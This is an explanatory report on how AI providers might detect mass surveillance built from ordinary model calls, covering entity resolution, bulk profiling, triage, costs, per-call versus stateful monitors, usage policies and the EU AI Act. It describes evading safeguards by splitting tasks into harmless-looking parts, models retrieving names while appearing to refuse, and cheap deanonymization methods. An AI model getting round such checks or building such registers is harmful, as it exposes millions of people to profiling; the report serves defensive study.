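# How AI providers could detect mass surveillance built from ordinary-looking model queries

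## What is the problem, and why does checking each query miss it?

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Providers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that run general-purpose models on computers they control and sell access to the models. Customers often use the models to read text for them, for example to summarise reviews, sort complaints or pull dates out of contracts.

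Suppose a customer sends 25 social media posts, each by a different person, and asks the model to summarise them and fill in a short form with each author's likely location, age group and political leaning. A market researcher or a political scientist might send the same request. But if the customer sends a million such requests, each covering 25 new people, the combined answers form a register of 25 million people and their politics. The figure of 25 comes from a real case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which someone building a commercial surveillance platform fed posts to Claude, Anthropic's model, in batches of roughly that size.

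A million requests might not stand out to a provider, because providers advertise services for work at this volume. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a standard product that accepts up to 100,000 requests or 256 megabytes per submission, handles each request independently and costs half the normal price. If each request is 2,000 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) and each answer is 1,000, the million requests would cost about $350 on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for high-volume classification and extraction. Requests of that length would reach the size limit before the request limit, so the customer would need about thirty submissions.

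### How a provider serves and checks a call

Customers who work at this volume send requests from their own software rather than typing them into a chat window. The software uses an application programming interface, or API, which is a fixed format for sending requests and receiving answers. The customer opens an account and receives a key, a secret string sent with every request, which Anthropic uses to identify the account. Each key belongs to one workspace, a subdivision of the account. A call is one request together with its answer.

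In the example calls in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the customer's software sends the name of a model, a limit on the length of the answer and a message, and receives the reply and a count of the tokens in each direction. The API is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between calls, so a customer who wants to continue a conversation has to resend all of it each time. (A newer option, still in beta, does store a conversation, but only until five minutes after the last request.) So when the model answers call number 700,000 in the example above, it has no access to the 699,999 calls before it.

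A provider may keep the text of a customer's calls for only a limited time, or not at all. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automatic classifiers. For customers approved for zero data retention, the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing.

Several checks can stop a call in progress. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the API may reject the input with an error, the model may decline in its own words, or a classifier (a separate program trained to recognise prohibited content) may cut the answer off partway. In Anthropic's sample refusal, the response carries the label "cyber" and a one-line explanation that the request could enable cyber harm. The label applies only to that call, including any earlier conversation the customer sent with it, and not to the customer's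 other work.

Checks of this kind can work well. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. When set to flag at most 5% of benign traces (records of an AI agent's work), the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful chunks of text, while a second language model reading the same material caught 72.7%. But each of those chunks was labeled as containing a harmful request or harmful help, so there was something in it to find. For the call with the 25 posts and the form, a better single-call classifier may only confirm more reliably that the call is ordinary.

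### Population-scale and targeted surveillance

Population-scale surveillance is the systematic collection or analysis of information about large numbers of people whom nobody individually suspects. Targeted surveillance starts with a suspicion about a particular person or organisation and then seeks information. Emmerson's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2014) drew this distinction for the UN General Assembly while examining mass digital surveillance used against terrorism.

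Surveillance can have many victims without being population-scale. Pegasus is spyware that infects a chosen person's phone, and the United Nations human rights office cites a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers of actual and potential Pegasus targets. At least 189 journalists and 85 human rights defenders were among those affected. An operator had to pick each of those numbers, whereas the operator of a register includes everyone and sorts them afterwards.

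The work behind such a register takes a few recurring forms:

- Entity resolution is deciding which records in one or more datasets refer to the same person.
- Bulk profiling is inferring the same set of attributes, such as location or political leaning, for many people.
- Communications triage is scoring or sorting messages and posts so that analysts read only the ones that score high.

Intelligence agencies did versions of this long before language models. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that the older platforms typically joined datasets on a shared identifier, such as a name or telephone number, and that analysts had to sort the information into categories before the software could use it. Language models can process reports, transcripts and posts without that sorting. They can also identify the writer of an anonymous text from its substance and style, and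 infer political ideology from text that never mentions it. Together, these abilities mean that the same work needs far fewer people.

### Harm that no single call contains

In February 2026, during a contract dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company objects to mass domestic surveillance. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that powerful AI can join this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for huge numbers of people.

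Amodei was writing about data and the picture it can give of one person. A year of a phone's locations, combined with its owner's browsing and contacts, reveals a great deal about the owner, even though the phone's location on one Tuesday afternoon reveals little.

The same point applies to calls, which also add up across people. One row of a register ("probably lives in Lyon, probably votes left") does its subject little damage when it appears alone in an answer to a student. The owner of a complete register can look up any name, or start from a trait and list everyone who shares it, which no single row allows. Just Security gives an example of what an analyst might then ask: who in this dataset is likely to take part in a protest against the immigration authorities? That question is worth asking only because the register covers so many people, and it takes the million calls together to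 provide that coverage.

Mass surveillance can harm people regardless of what it records about them. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties organisations, warned a federal appeals court that AI tools applied to the government's immense datasets can invade privacy, chill speech and facilitate discriminatory profiling. For example, people may stop posting because they believe someone is scoring their posts, and checking each query would miss this harm because no single query causes it.

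A request for instructions for making a nerve agent is different, because the answer itself may be harmful and the customer needs it only once. The single call is the right thing to check there, since blocking it withholds the answer. Blocking is much less effective against a register. If a filter stopped half of the million profiling calls, the customer would still have a register of 12.5 million people and could reword the blocked calls and send them again. A million calls do give the provider far more to notice than one call does, but only if somebody examines them together.

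Adding up the results of single-call checks doesn't achieve that. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and the click is the same in both cases. According to the paper, the usual practice is to classify each interaction and then compute something like a violation rate for each user. If every click in a click farm passes, the violation rate is zero. The rate is also zero for a register in which every form passes, however many forms there are.

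Attackers in other fields have to split up their work deliberately to make each query look harmless. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking campaign against thirty victims whose operators divided the job into small, defensive-sounding tasks, such as "map this system", so that no single session revealed the attack. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. Surveillance of a population hardly needs this deliberate splitting, because a model can profile one person's posts without seeing anyone else's. An operator who wasn't trying to hide would probably still submit each person's posts separately.

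OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and that the company's existing safeguards for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually.

### Monitors and their errors

A stateless monitor judges each call alone, while a stateful monitor judges it together with earlier calls from one or more accounts. A stateful monitor should cover the whole workload, meaning all the calls that serve one customer's task, however many accounts or days they span.

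To assemble a workload, the provider needs linkage, which is evidence that different accounts or calls belong to the same actor. The API key links calls within one account. Linking separate accounts takes other evidence, such as shared infrastructure, and sometimes there is none. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines this problem for model copying, where a rival collects a model's answers to train an imitation, rather than for surveillance. When copying campaigns were spread over many accounts, monitors that watched one account at a time caught essentially none of them. Monitoring groups of accounts helped, but it introduced a new kind of error, because an innocent customer testing a model from ten accounts looks like a copier.

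Three numbers describe how often a detector makes such mistakes. The base rate is the share of all customers who are running surveillance. The false positive rate is the share of innocent customers whom the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged customers who are actually running surveillance, and it is the number that matters to whoever decides whether to close an account.

A detector with a low false positive rate can still have very low precision. If a provider has 100,000 customers and ten of them run surveillance, the base rate is 0.01%. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will also flag about 1,000 innocent customers. Only nine of the roughly 1,009 flagged customers run surveillance, so precision is a little under 1%.

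Brown and colleagues measure false positives per conversation, and Alfano and colleagues allowed false flags on 5% of benign traces, so neither figure is the share of innocent customers who would be flagged. At a 5% rate, an innocent company whose software produces 1,000 traces could collect about 50 false flags. A rule that acted on any single flag would therefore eventually catch nearly every heavy user.

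### What stands in the way

Even a provider that examines whole workloads faces three difficulties.

Look-alike workloads are permitted uses whose calls resemble those of a surveillance operation. A retailer that merges two customer lists is doing entity resolution, and a bank that screens its clients for money laundering scores many people it has no particular reason to suspect. Content moderation, which Anthropic lists among the intended uses of its batch product, sorts posts in much the same way as communications triage. Volume and repetition alone are therefore poor evidence of surveillance, and the prompts may not state the purpose that would distinguish it from permitted work.

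The evidence is also spread out. An operator can divide a workload among accounts, among rival providers that each see a part, and over months, while the provider's logs go back only 30 days. The provider may never see the register itself, which is the evidence it would most want, because the customer collects the posts elsewhere and assembles the answers in a database on its own computers.

Finally, monitoring for surveillance also means watching people. Each of those million prompts contains the words of 25 strangers, and innocent customers' prompts contain medical notes, legal files and private letters. Sumers and colleagues point out that human review of traffic no classifier has flagged raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern services. Comparing calls over time generally requires keeping them, or at least something derived from them. A provider that stored and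 cross-referenced every prompt to find customers building registers of people would have copies of those people's posts on its own servers.

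## How does surveillance break down into ordinary model calls?

Entity resolution, bulk profiling and communications triage reach a provider as long runs of short, similar requests. The customer's software does the steps in between, so the provider sees only part of each job, and that part varies by workload.

### Entity resolution

Entity resolution takes lists of people, such as a membership roll and a file of phone accounts, and groups the records that belong to the same person. The classic procedure has three steps: blocking, pairwise comparison and clustering.

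Blocking is necessary because a large list has too many pairs of records to compare them all. A list of n records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million records give about 500 billion. A blocking program uses a fast search to discard almost all of them, keeping only pairs that have something in common, such as a phone number or a few letters of a name. If it keeps 20 candidates for each record, that makes 20 million combinations, but each pair is counted twice, once from each record, so about 10 million pairs remain.

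Pairwise comparison decides whether the two records in a pair refer to the same person. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method in 1969. For each field, let m be the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to one person, and u the probability that it agrees when they belong to two different people. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's match weight. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is negative as long as m is larger than u. Each extra point of weight doubles the odds that the records match. With invented but plausible values, a comparison might look like this:

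| Field | m | u | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | agrees | +6.6 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | agrees | +6.5 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 0.00005 | agrees | +14.2 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | differs | −2.3 |

The weights add up to 25.0. But if a record has one true partner among a million others, a random pair starts at odds of one in a million, which is a weight of −19.9. That leaves 5.1, or odds of about 33 to 1, so the chance of a match is 97%. Without the matching first name it would be only 27%, because in a list that long a few strangers will share a surname and a date of birth. (The sum assumes that the fields vary independently, which is only roughly true: first names go in and out of fashion, so they carry some information about age.)

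A language model can replace this calculation by reading the two records and giving a verdict. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues tested this in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), using data from OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists and similar registers from 45 jurisdictions. Each call gave the model two records and asked it to look for contradictions between them. The model answered "positive" or "negative" with a short reason.

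The best model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 99.0%, against 91.3% for the rule-based program that OpenSanctions had been using. F1 combines precision (here, the share of claimed matches that are right) with recall (the share of true matches that the system finds). About 77% of the test pairs were true matches, so a program that always answered "same person" would score 87.0%, only 4.3 points below the rule-based program. False matches fell from 14.1% of all pairs with the rule-based program to 0.9% with GPT-4o. The rule-based program gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to a pair of men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name and can be told apart only by their identity numbers and their fathers' names.

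Clustering then joins the matched pairs into groups. If record A matches B and B matches C, all three are assigned to one person, so a single wrong link can merge two strangers. Ordinary software can do this step without a model, or the customer can put several records into one prompt and have the model sort them into groups. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that grouping records this way took 12 to 108 times fewer calls than asking about pairs, and cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 22. If the reduction held at larger scale, the 10 million comparisons above would shrink to about 93,000 to 830,000 calls.

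Even the pairwise version is cheap after blocking. Comparing two short records takes fewer tokens than the profiling calls priced earlier at $350 per million, so the 10 million comparisons left after blocking should cost less than $3,500. Without blocking, comparing all 500 billion pairs would cost up to $175 million at the same rate.

In the provider's logs, pairwise matching would appear as one instruction repeated millions of times, each time followed by two small records and an answer of about a sentence. Each record would appear about 20 times, paired with a different record each time. This is unusual, because software that summarises reviews or answers customers would rarely need to send the same text 20 times. The traffic would probably arrive in a burst whenever the customer obtained a new list. If the customer uses the clustering method, most of the repetition disappears.

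### Matching people from their writing

The match weight can only be calculated from fields that can be compared, and a pseudonymous account may offer only posts, with no name, birth date or phone number. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tests whether models can match people by what they write about.

Researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent, a model that can run web searches and decide what to search for next. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and a wrong person in 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

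In a second, larger experiment, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, without using web search. A model condensed each account's posts into a short biography. An embedding model turned each biography into a list of numbers, with similar biographies getting similar numbers, and a search picked the 100 nearest accounts for each profile. A cheap model chose one of the 100 or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the claimed matches were right, the system found 45.1% of the owners. An older method, which compared listed attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

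The structure is the same as before, with the search over biographies as the blocking step. The researchers acknowledge that the success rates are probably inflated, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying hard to hide. People who have written more are also much easier to identify. When the team tried to match Reddit users' posts in the main film forum to their posts in smaller film forums, it identified 8.5% of the users at 90% precision. Among users who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both places, it identified 48.1%.

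Interviews are another source of unsigned text. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 scientists, after redacting identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works, and in some cases to a single person. Lermen and colleagues later identified nine of 33 and made two more identifications that looked wrong. Li and Lermen's team both had to judge their own matches because the dataset doesn't include the interviewees' identities.

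*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 model set-ups on 822 synthetic interviews, generated from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The best five set-ups named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. The models also labelled their answers by confidence, and for the six strongest set-ups, high-confidence answers were right 89% to 97% of the time. An operator could therefore keep those answers and discard the rest without checking anything by hand.

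Everyone in the test had a public web page, so these figures are not estimates for the general population. When the same researchers went through all 1,250 real interviews, they could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. That percentage is still a lot of people when the target is a whole population.

How the operator runs the job determines what a provider would see. The version with embeddings breaks down into ordinary summarising, searching and ranking, so Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting it. Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the task into harmless-looking parts. The agent version gives the provider clearer evidence because the model writes the search queries and reads the results. It starts with a description of an unnamed person, and its searches narrow towards a name.

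That trail can remain even when the final answer looks harmless. Wen and Li reran 143 interviews with an instruction not to identify anyone, and average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had retrieved that name during its searches, and 58% still described the person's job, institution or other distinguishing details. A monitor that checked only final answers would count all of those responses as refusals.

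### Bulk profiling

In bulk profiling, the customer sends whatever it has collected about a person and receives one row of a table, with the same columns for everybody. The model fills in the columns by attribute inference, which means working out facts that the text implies but doesn't state. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blogger who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. Drivers make that turn in Melbourne, so the blogger probably lives there. Robin Staab and colleagues had shown by 2024 that models could infer location, occupation and income from Reddit posts this way, and researchers have since mostly studied the method's limits.

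A typical call contains instructions, a batch of posts and a list of fields to fill in. The fields have to stay the same from call to call so that the customer's database can load the answers. The list can be long. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks on social media, uses 28 attributes in four groups and attaches a sensitivity level to each value. In Anthropic's case with the batches of 25 posts, the operator also asked for confidence ratings.

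Casoria and Romano (2026) built such a system in *Social-HUMINT* and had its subjects grade the results. The system read the LinkedIn and Facebook pages of 14 volunteers, extracted the stated facts, inferred others and merged everything into a profile of each person. This took about nine model calls and 81,200 tokens per person, and cost $0.14 to $0.18 each with models from 2024 and 2025. Extraction reached an F1 of 97.3%, and the volunteers rated the inferred attributes, such as career trajectory and awareness of security, at 4.73 out of 5 on average. The sample was small, though, and people can be generous when rating descriptions of themselves.

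The most useful experiment for a provider is in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, where Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a writer was a Republican or a Democrat and to give a confidence score from 1 to 5. The writers were 3,511 members of a debating site and about 2,000 Reddit users. For Reddit, the researchers combined each user's comments in each forum into a single text, which gave about 46,000 texts, or about 23 per person.

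On texts from non-political forums, GPT-4o scored 0.606 when it judged each text alone, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The score rose to 0.799 when the researchers took a vote among only the model's most confident answers for each user. Most individual answers were therefore little better than guesses, and a provider would not see the step that combined them into a useful result.

The Reddit users in that study were popular members of partisan forums, so ordinary people may be harder to classify. Accuracy also varies by attribute. *GraphProfiler* (2026) reports success rates of 86.7% on SynthPAI, a synthetic test with eight attributes, and 84.6% on the PANDORA dataset. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), models read 50 posts per user to infer occupation and interests, and most models did worse with finer categories.

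A model can infer personal traits from material the person didn't write. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model given only the ads people had been shown online identified their gender correctly 76% of the time, but their party preference only 42% of the time.

Operators use confidence scores to decide which rows to trust, but models differ in how well they produce them. Just Security cites a study in which five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. Casoria and Romano found the opposite, with models' confidence consistently below the volunteers' ratings. In Wen and Li's interview test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it rated its confidence "very high" but only 44% when it rated it "high". An operator who doesn't test for this will build a register full of mistakes marked as high-confidence, which the people listed in it can't correct.

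Bulk profiling leaves a trace of queries that fill in the same form for many different people. The field names are the most informative part, because a field for political leaning or religion has fewer innocent explanations than one for product complaints, although researchers and pollsters also record political leaning and religion. The number of people profiled keeps growing through the job, while the instructions hardly change. The queries may not follow a daily pattern if the customer is profiling a stored collection of posts.

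### Communications triage

Triage sorts posts, chats or news articles as they arrive. A first call scores each item against a written standard, for example from 0 to 10 for relevance to a planned protest. Further calls translate and summarise the items that score above a threshold and identify the people involved. The last call of the day might combine the summaries into a briefing.

Triage can be useful to an operator even when most of the messages it flags are irrelevant. Suppose a million messages arrive in a day and 1,000 of them are of interest. A scorer that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will pass on 900 relevant messages and 19,980 irrelevant ones. Only about 4% of the flagged messages are relevant, but the analysts now have about 21,000 messages to deal with instead of a million, and a second, more careful model can reduce that number again. This is a success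 for the operator, but it wrongly draws attention to the writers of nearly 20,000 messages a day.

The political study by Lee and colleagues is the closest guide to how accurately a model is likely to score a single message, since a triage system also judges one text at a time. GPT-4o's accuracy was close to chance on the texts where it was least confident and above 0.8 where it was most confident. If a triage system escalated only confident scores, the scores it escalated would therefore be more accurate, but it would miss a good deal, and on Reddit most of the texts fell at the low-confidence end.

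Translation lets an analyst who can't read Arabic or Uyghur run such a system, scoring messages in those languages and getting the summaries in Chinese or English. Anthropic describes one operator who turned messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into structured Chinese-language records.

A triage workload consists of many short calls that return little more than a number, and far fewer long calls that include some of the same messages again. The traffic follows a working schedule because somebody is waiting for the briefing. New calls arrive every day for as long as the operator stays interested, whereas a register of people's politics can be complete after a month.

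Triage also tends to reveal its purpose more readily than the other two workloads, because the operator has to describe in the prompt what they are worried about so that the model can score messages for it. Matching and profiling prompts can be as neutral as "same person or not?" and "fill in this form". Operators can still choose bland words for a triage prompt, such as "reputational risk", which could cover a great deal.

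Query volume is a poor guide to whether an account is doing surveillance. Anthropic disrupted one system that scored foreign news articles for political sensitivity and turned them into government briefings. It handled between 15 and a little over 30 articles a day, and a student writing a dissertation could generate more traffic.

### What a million profiles would cost

Suppose an operator wants to profile a million people from 50 posts each, the number that *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* used. At 25 posts per call, those 50 million posts take two million calls, or two per person.

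If posts average 60 tokens, a prompt with 25 posts and 500 tokens of instructions is 2,000 tokens long. An answer with 28 fields, each with a value, a confidence score and a few words of explanation, might take 1,000 tokens. The whole job then uses four billion input tokens and two billion output tokens. At the Haiku 5.5 batch rate of $350 per million calls of this size, it costs about $700, or 0.07 cents per person. Ordinary software can merge each person's two forms by keeping the answer with the higher confidence score for each field.

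Deeper work on each person costs far more:

| Work | Cost per person | Cost for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Form filled from 50 posts (the estimate above) | $0.0007 | $700 |
| Profile from LinkedIn and Facebook pages (Casoria and Romano) | $0.14–0.18 | $140,000–180,000 |
| Web search starting from a name and an affiliation (Chen and colleagues) | under $3 | under $3 million |
| Web search to name a pseudonymous account (Lermen and colleagues) | $1–4 | $1–4 million |

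The lower three rows use the researchers' own costs, mostly with older models, so the same work may be cheaper now. The web search by Chen and colleagues took under ten minutes per person and produced profiles that were over 90% accurate. An operator has little reason to run that search on everybody. It could fill in the cheap form for a million people, pick out the one in a thousand who look interesting, and search for only those people, at a total cost of $1,000 to $4,000. The provider would then see a large, routine workload and a small, intrusive one, possibly days apart and from different accounts.

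Two million calls spread over 30 days come to about 67,000 a day, or 46 a minute. Because batches have a size limit, the operator would submit about sixty of them, two a day. Businesses don't usually disclose their model traffic, so the comparison here is with an invented online retailer. If it handles 10,000 customer conversations a day and makes seven calls for each, to classify the message, look up the order, draft a reply and so on, it sends 70,000 calls a day. The profiling job would produce slightly less traffic than that, so neither its volume nor its bill of $700 a month would attract attention.

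An operator can also easily change the number of calls. With one post per call, the same job takes 50 million calls. With 500 posts per call, covering ten people at a time, it takes 100,000. Either way, the posts total about three billion tokens. A limit on calls would therefore catch only operators who don't bother to batch posts.

It is better to count people than calls, because the number of people stays at a million however the operator packs the posts. But people are harder to count. A profiling call works just as well with a serial number in place of a name, and the customer can keep the key that connects the two in its own database. The provider could still count the serial numbers, but it would have to read the text beside them to tell whether each one stands for a person, a product or a support ticket.

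## Which uses are forbidden, and which permitted uses look the same?

Once a provider finds that a workload profiles a million people, it still has to decide whether that breaks its usage policy, which applies to everyone who uses its models. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced new versions of their policies in November 2026. Neither company sets a number of people above which analysis counts as surveillance. Most of the relevant clauses depend on whether the people consented or on what the customer wants the results for.

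### What Anthropic forbids

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. According to the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and they draw partly on surveillance misuse the company saw over the previous year.

The broadest surveillance clause forbids customers from targeting or tracking a person without consent by monitoring their location, movements, online activities, communications or associations. It also covers "analysis of previously collected data". Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for software teams, reads this as treating a search of old chat logs to track individuals the same as tracking them live. Covering stored data closes a large gap, because the operator of a register would often work from stored posts.

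Other clauses in the same section forbid customers to:

- build or improve tools designed for the forbidden kinds of surveillance;
- identify or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity, or compile dossiers on them, in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them;
- score people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent;
- make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest;
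- pick out content for a government to censor.

Because of the clause on tools, a customer can break the policy with very few calls. Someone might have Claude write the program that collects and matches the records, then run it for a year on another company's model.

Anthropic also lists work that the section does not prohibit. Customers may analyse or track people who have agreed to it, for example by screening a financial account for fraud or money laundering. They may also analyse aggregated or anonymised data, moderate content, and do journalism or authorised security research, as long as none of these serves a forbidden purpose.

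It is hard to say which clause the register of 25 million people and their politics would break. Anthropic forbids sorting people by political opinion, but only when the customer infers the opinion from biometric data such as faces, and this register uses posts. Filling in one form about a person may not count as tracking them. The clause on dossiers fits better, but only if the operator wants the rows for surveillance. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page about AI agents, comes closest, because it forbids profiles based on protected attributes or sensitive characteristics.

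Suppose a political scientist has the model fill in the same forms, then publishes only the average for each region and deletes the rest. That looks like aggregated analysis, which Anthropic permits. The political scientist and the surveillance operator send identical calls, and their projects differ only in what they do with the answers afterwards, on computers Anthropic can't see.

The November changes also removed one reason to suspect a form with a field for political leaning. Anthropic used to forbid "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", but Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that this rule is gone. A campaign that estimates how each voter leans must still comply with the surveillance section, but the targeting alone no longer breaks a rule.

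### What OpenAI and Google forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, still prohibit political campaigning. Their privacy rules start with a general ban on aggregating, monitoring, profiling or distributing people's private or sensitive information without their authorization.

It then forbids customers from evaluating or classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which includes profiling them and inferring sensitive attributes. This clause has no condition about consent or purpose, so if OpenAI applies the words literally, the first batch of 25 posts with a field for politics would already break it, and so would a pollster's batch. Another clause forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personal traits.

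OpenAI also requires its own review and approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses. The previous OpenAI policy did not mention law enforcement in that rule. (Anthropic can tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers.)

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. One clause forbids content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". Another forbids using personal data without "legally-required consent", which is weaker because the law often doesn't require consent. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

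### What a single call can show

The main clauses combine an act with a further condition:

| Clause | Act | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking (Anthropic) | Monitoring someone's location, online activity, messages or associations | No consent |
| Scoring (Anthropic) | Rating someone's trustworthiness or social behaviour | No notice or consent |
| Unmasking and dossiers (Anthropic) | Naming a pseudonymous person, or compiling information about someone | A purpose of harassing, intimidating, surveilling or harming them |
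| Tools (Anthropic) | Building or improving software | A design meant for forbidden surveillance |
| Profiles for sale (Anthropic) | Combining personal data from several sources for third parties | No awareness and agreement, and a link to another forbidden use |
| Criminal justice (Anthropic) | Suggesting whom to investigate, charge or arrest | None |
| Private information (OpenAI) | Aggregating, monitoring, profiling or distributing it | No authorization |
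| Classification (OpenAI) | Sorting people by behaviour or traits, or inferring sensitive attributes | None |
| Tracking (Google) | Tracking or monitoring people | No consent |

A provider can usually tell from a call what the model is being asked to do, but nothing in a batch of posts shows whether the people who wrote them agreed to the analysis. A statement in the prompt that "all users have opted in" doesn't prove consent, because a surveillance operator could write the same thing. A triage prompt sometimes reveals the purpose of the analysis, but a matching or profiling prompt rarely does.

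OpenAI's approval rule is unusual because OpenAI knows which agencies it has approved. But it still has to find out whether a customer is working for an agency, and a contractor's account might not show that.

Since providers can rarely confirm consent or purpose, they may have to act on suspicion. Anthropic's old policy allowed penalties "if we learn that you have violated" the rules. As Rijo points out, the new policy requires only a suspicion that a customer may have broken them, and it adds warnings and limits to the list of possible responses. This makes the rules easier to enforce, but it risks penalizing innocent customers whose work resembles surveillance.

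### Why the number of people doesn't settle it

Anthropic's clause on tracking protects "a person", so it applies to someone who stalks a former partner as much as to someone who monitors a city. Anthropic uses the words "mass surveillance" on its help page for agents, in an item about surveillance across several websites. OpenAI mentions mass domestic surveillance only when describing the principles that its national security and law enforcement customers must follow. Neither passage gives a numerical threshold for what counts as mass surveillance.

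A numerical threshold would probably be a poor definition of mass surveillance. A cutoff of 100,000 people would catch a retailer merging two lists of a million shoppers but miss the system described earlier that briefed a government on no more than about 30 news articles a day. The number of people is more useful for deciding which accounts to examine first, because a mistake about a register of millions does more damage than a mistake about a list of fifty.

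### What the EU AI Act adds

The policies above are private rules, and the usual penalty for breaking them is losing access. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans some uses of AI by law. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). In 2026 the EU amended the Act, delaying some other duties and adding a ban on AI-generated intimate images made without consent, which applies from 2 December. The maximum fine for breaching the new ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The same maximum applies to the older bans.

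Several of the older bans bear on surveillance. One restricts live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, and another forbids using biometric data to infer traits such as political opinions. Three others need more explanation:

- **Social scoring.** The Act bans evaluating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to certain kinds of unfavourable treatment. The treatment must either have nothing to do with the setting the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.
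- **Face scraping.** Nobody may use AI to build or expand a facial recognition database through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV.
- **Crime prediction.** The Act bans assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

Of the three bans, only the one on face scraping depends on breadth, because it covers only "untargeted" scraping. It wouldn't apply to a register compiled from written posts. A provider might recognise face scraping if an AI agent saved photographs from one profile page after another. The ban on social scoring depends on how somebody later treats the person scored, which happens away from the model. The word "solely" in the ban on crime prediction causes a similar problem, because a provider that sees one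 call can't tell what other evidence the customer has.

The Act therefore doesn't clearly ban the register of 25 million people, although the EU's data protection law restricts the processing of data about political opinions. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't apply to much of the surveillance that intelligence agencies might do.

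### Permitted work that produces the same calls

The table pairs each surveillance workload with permitted or commonly accepted work that resembles it, and gives a fact from outside the calls that would help tell the two apart.

| Workload | Look-alike | What the calls have in common | Outside fact that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity resolution | Merging customer records | Two short records and the question "same person?" | Both lists come from the company's own sales |
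| Entity resolution | Money-laundering screening | Names and birth dates checked against a list of suspects | The customer is a licensed bank and the names belong to its account holders |
| Bulk profiling | Epidemiology | One form per person, with age, location, contacts and symptoms | A health authority or ethics board approved the study |
| Bulk profiling | Investigative journalism | Profiles compiled from leaks, posts and public registers | A known news organisation is preparing a story |
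| Communications triage | Legal document review | Thousands of private emails scored for relevance | There is a real court case, and the client holds the emails lawfully |
| Communications triage | Support-ticket sorting | Messages scored for urgency and topic | The writers sent the messages to the company themselves |
| Communications triage | Content moderation | Posts scored against a written standard | The customer runs the platform, and a high score leads to removal of the post rather than a file on its author |
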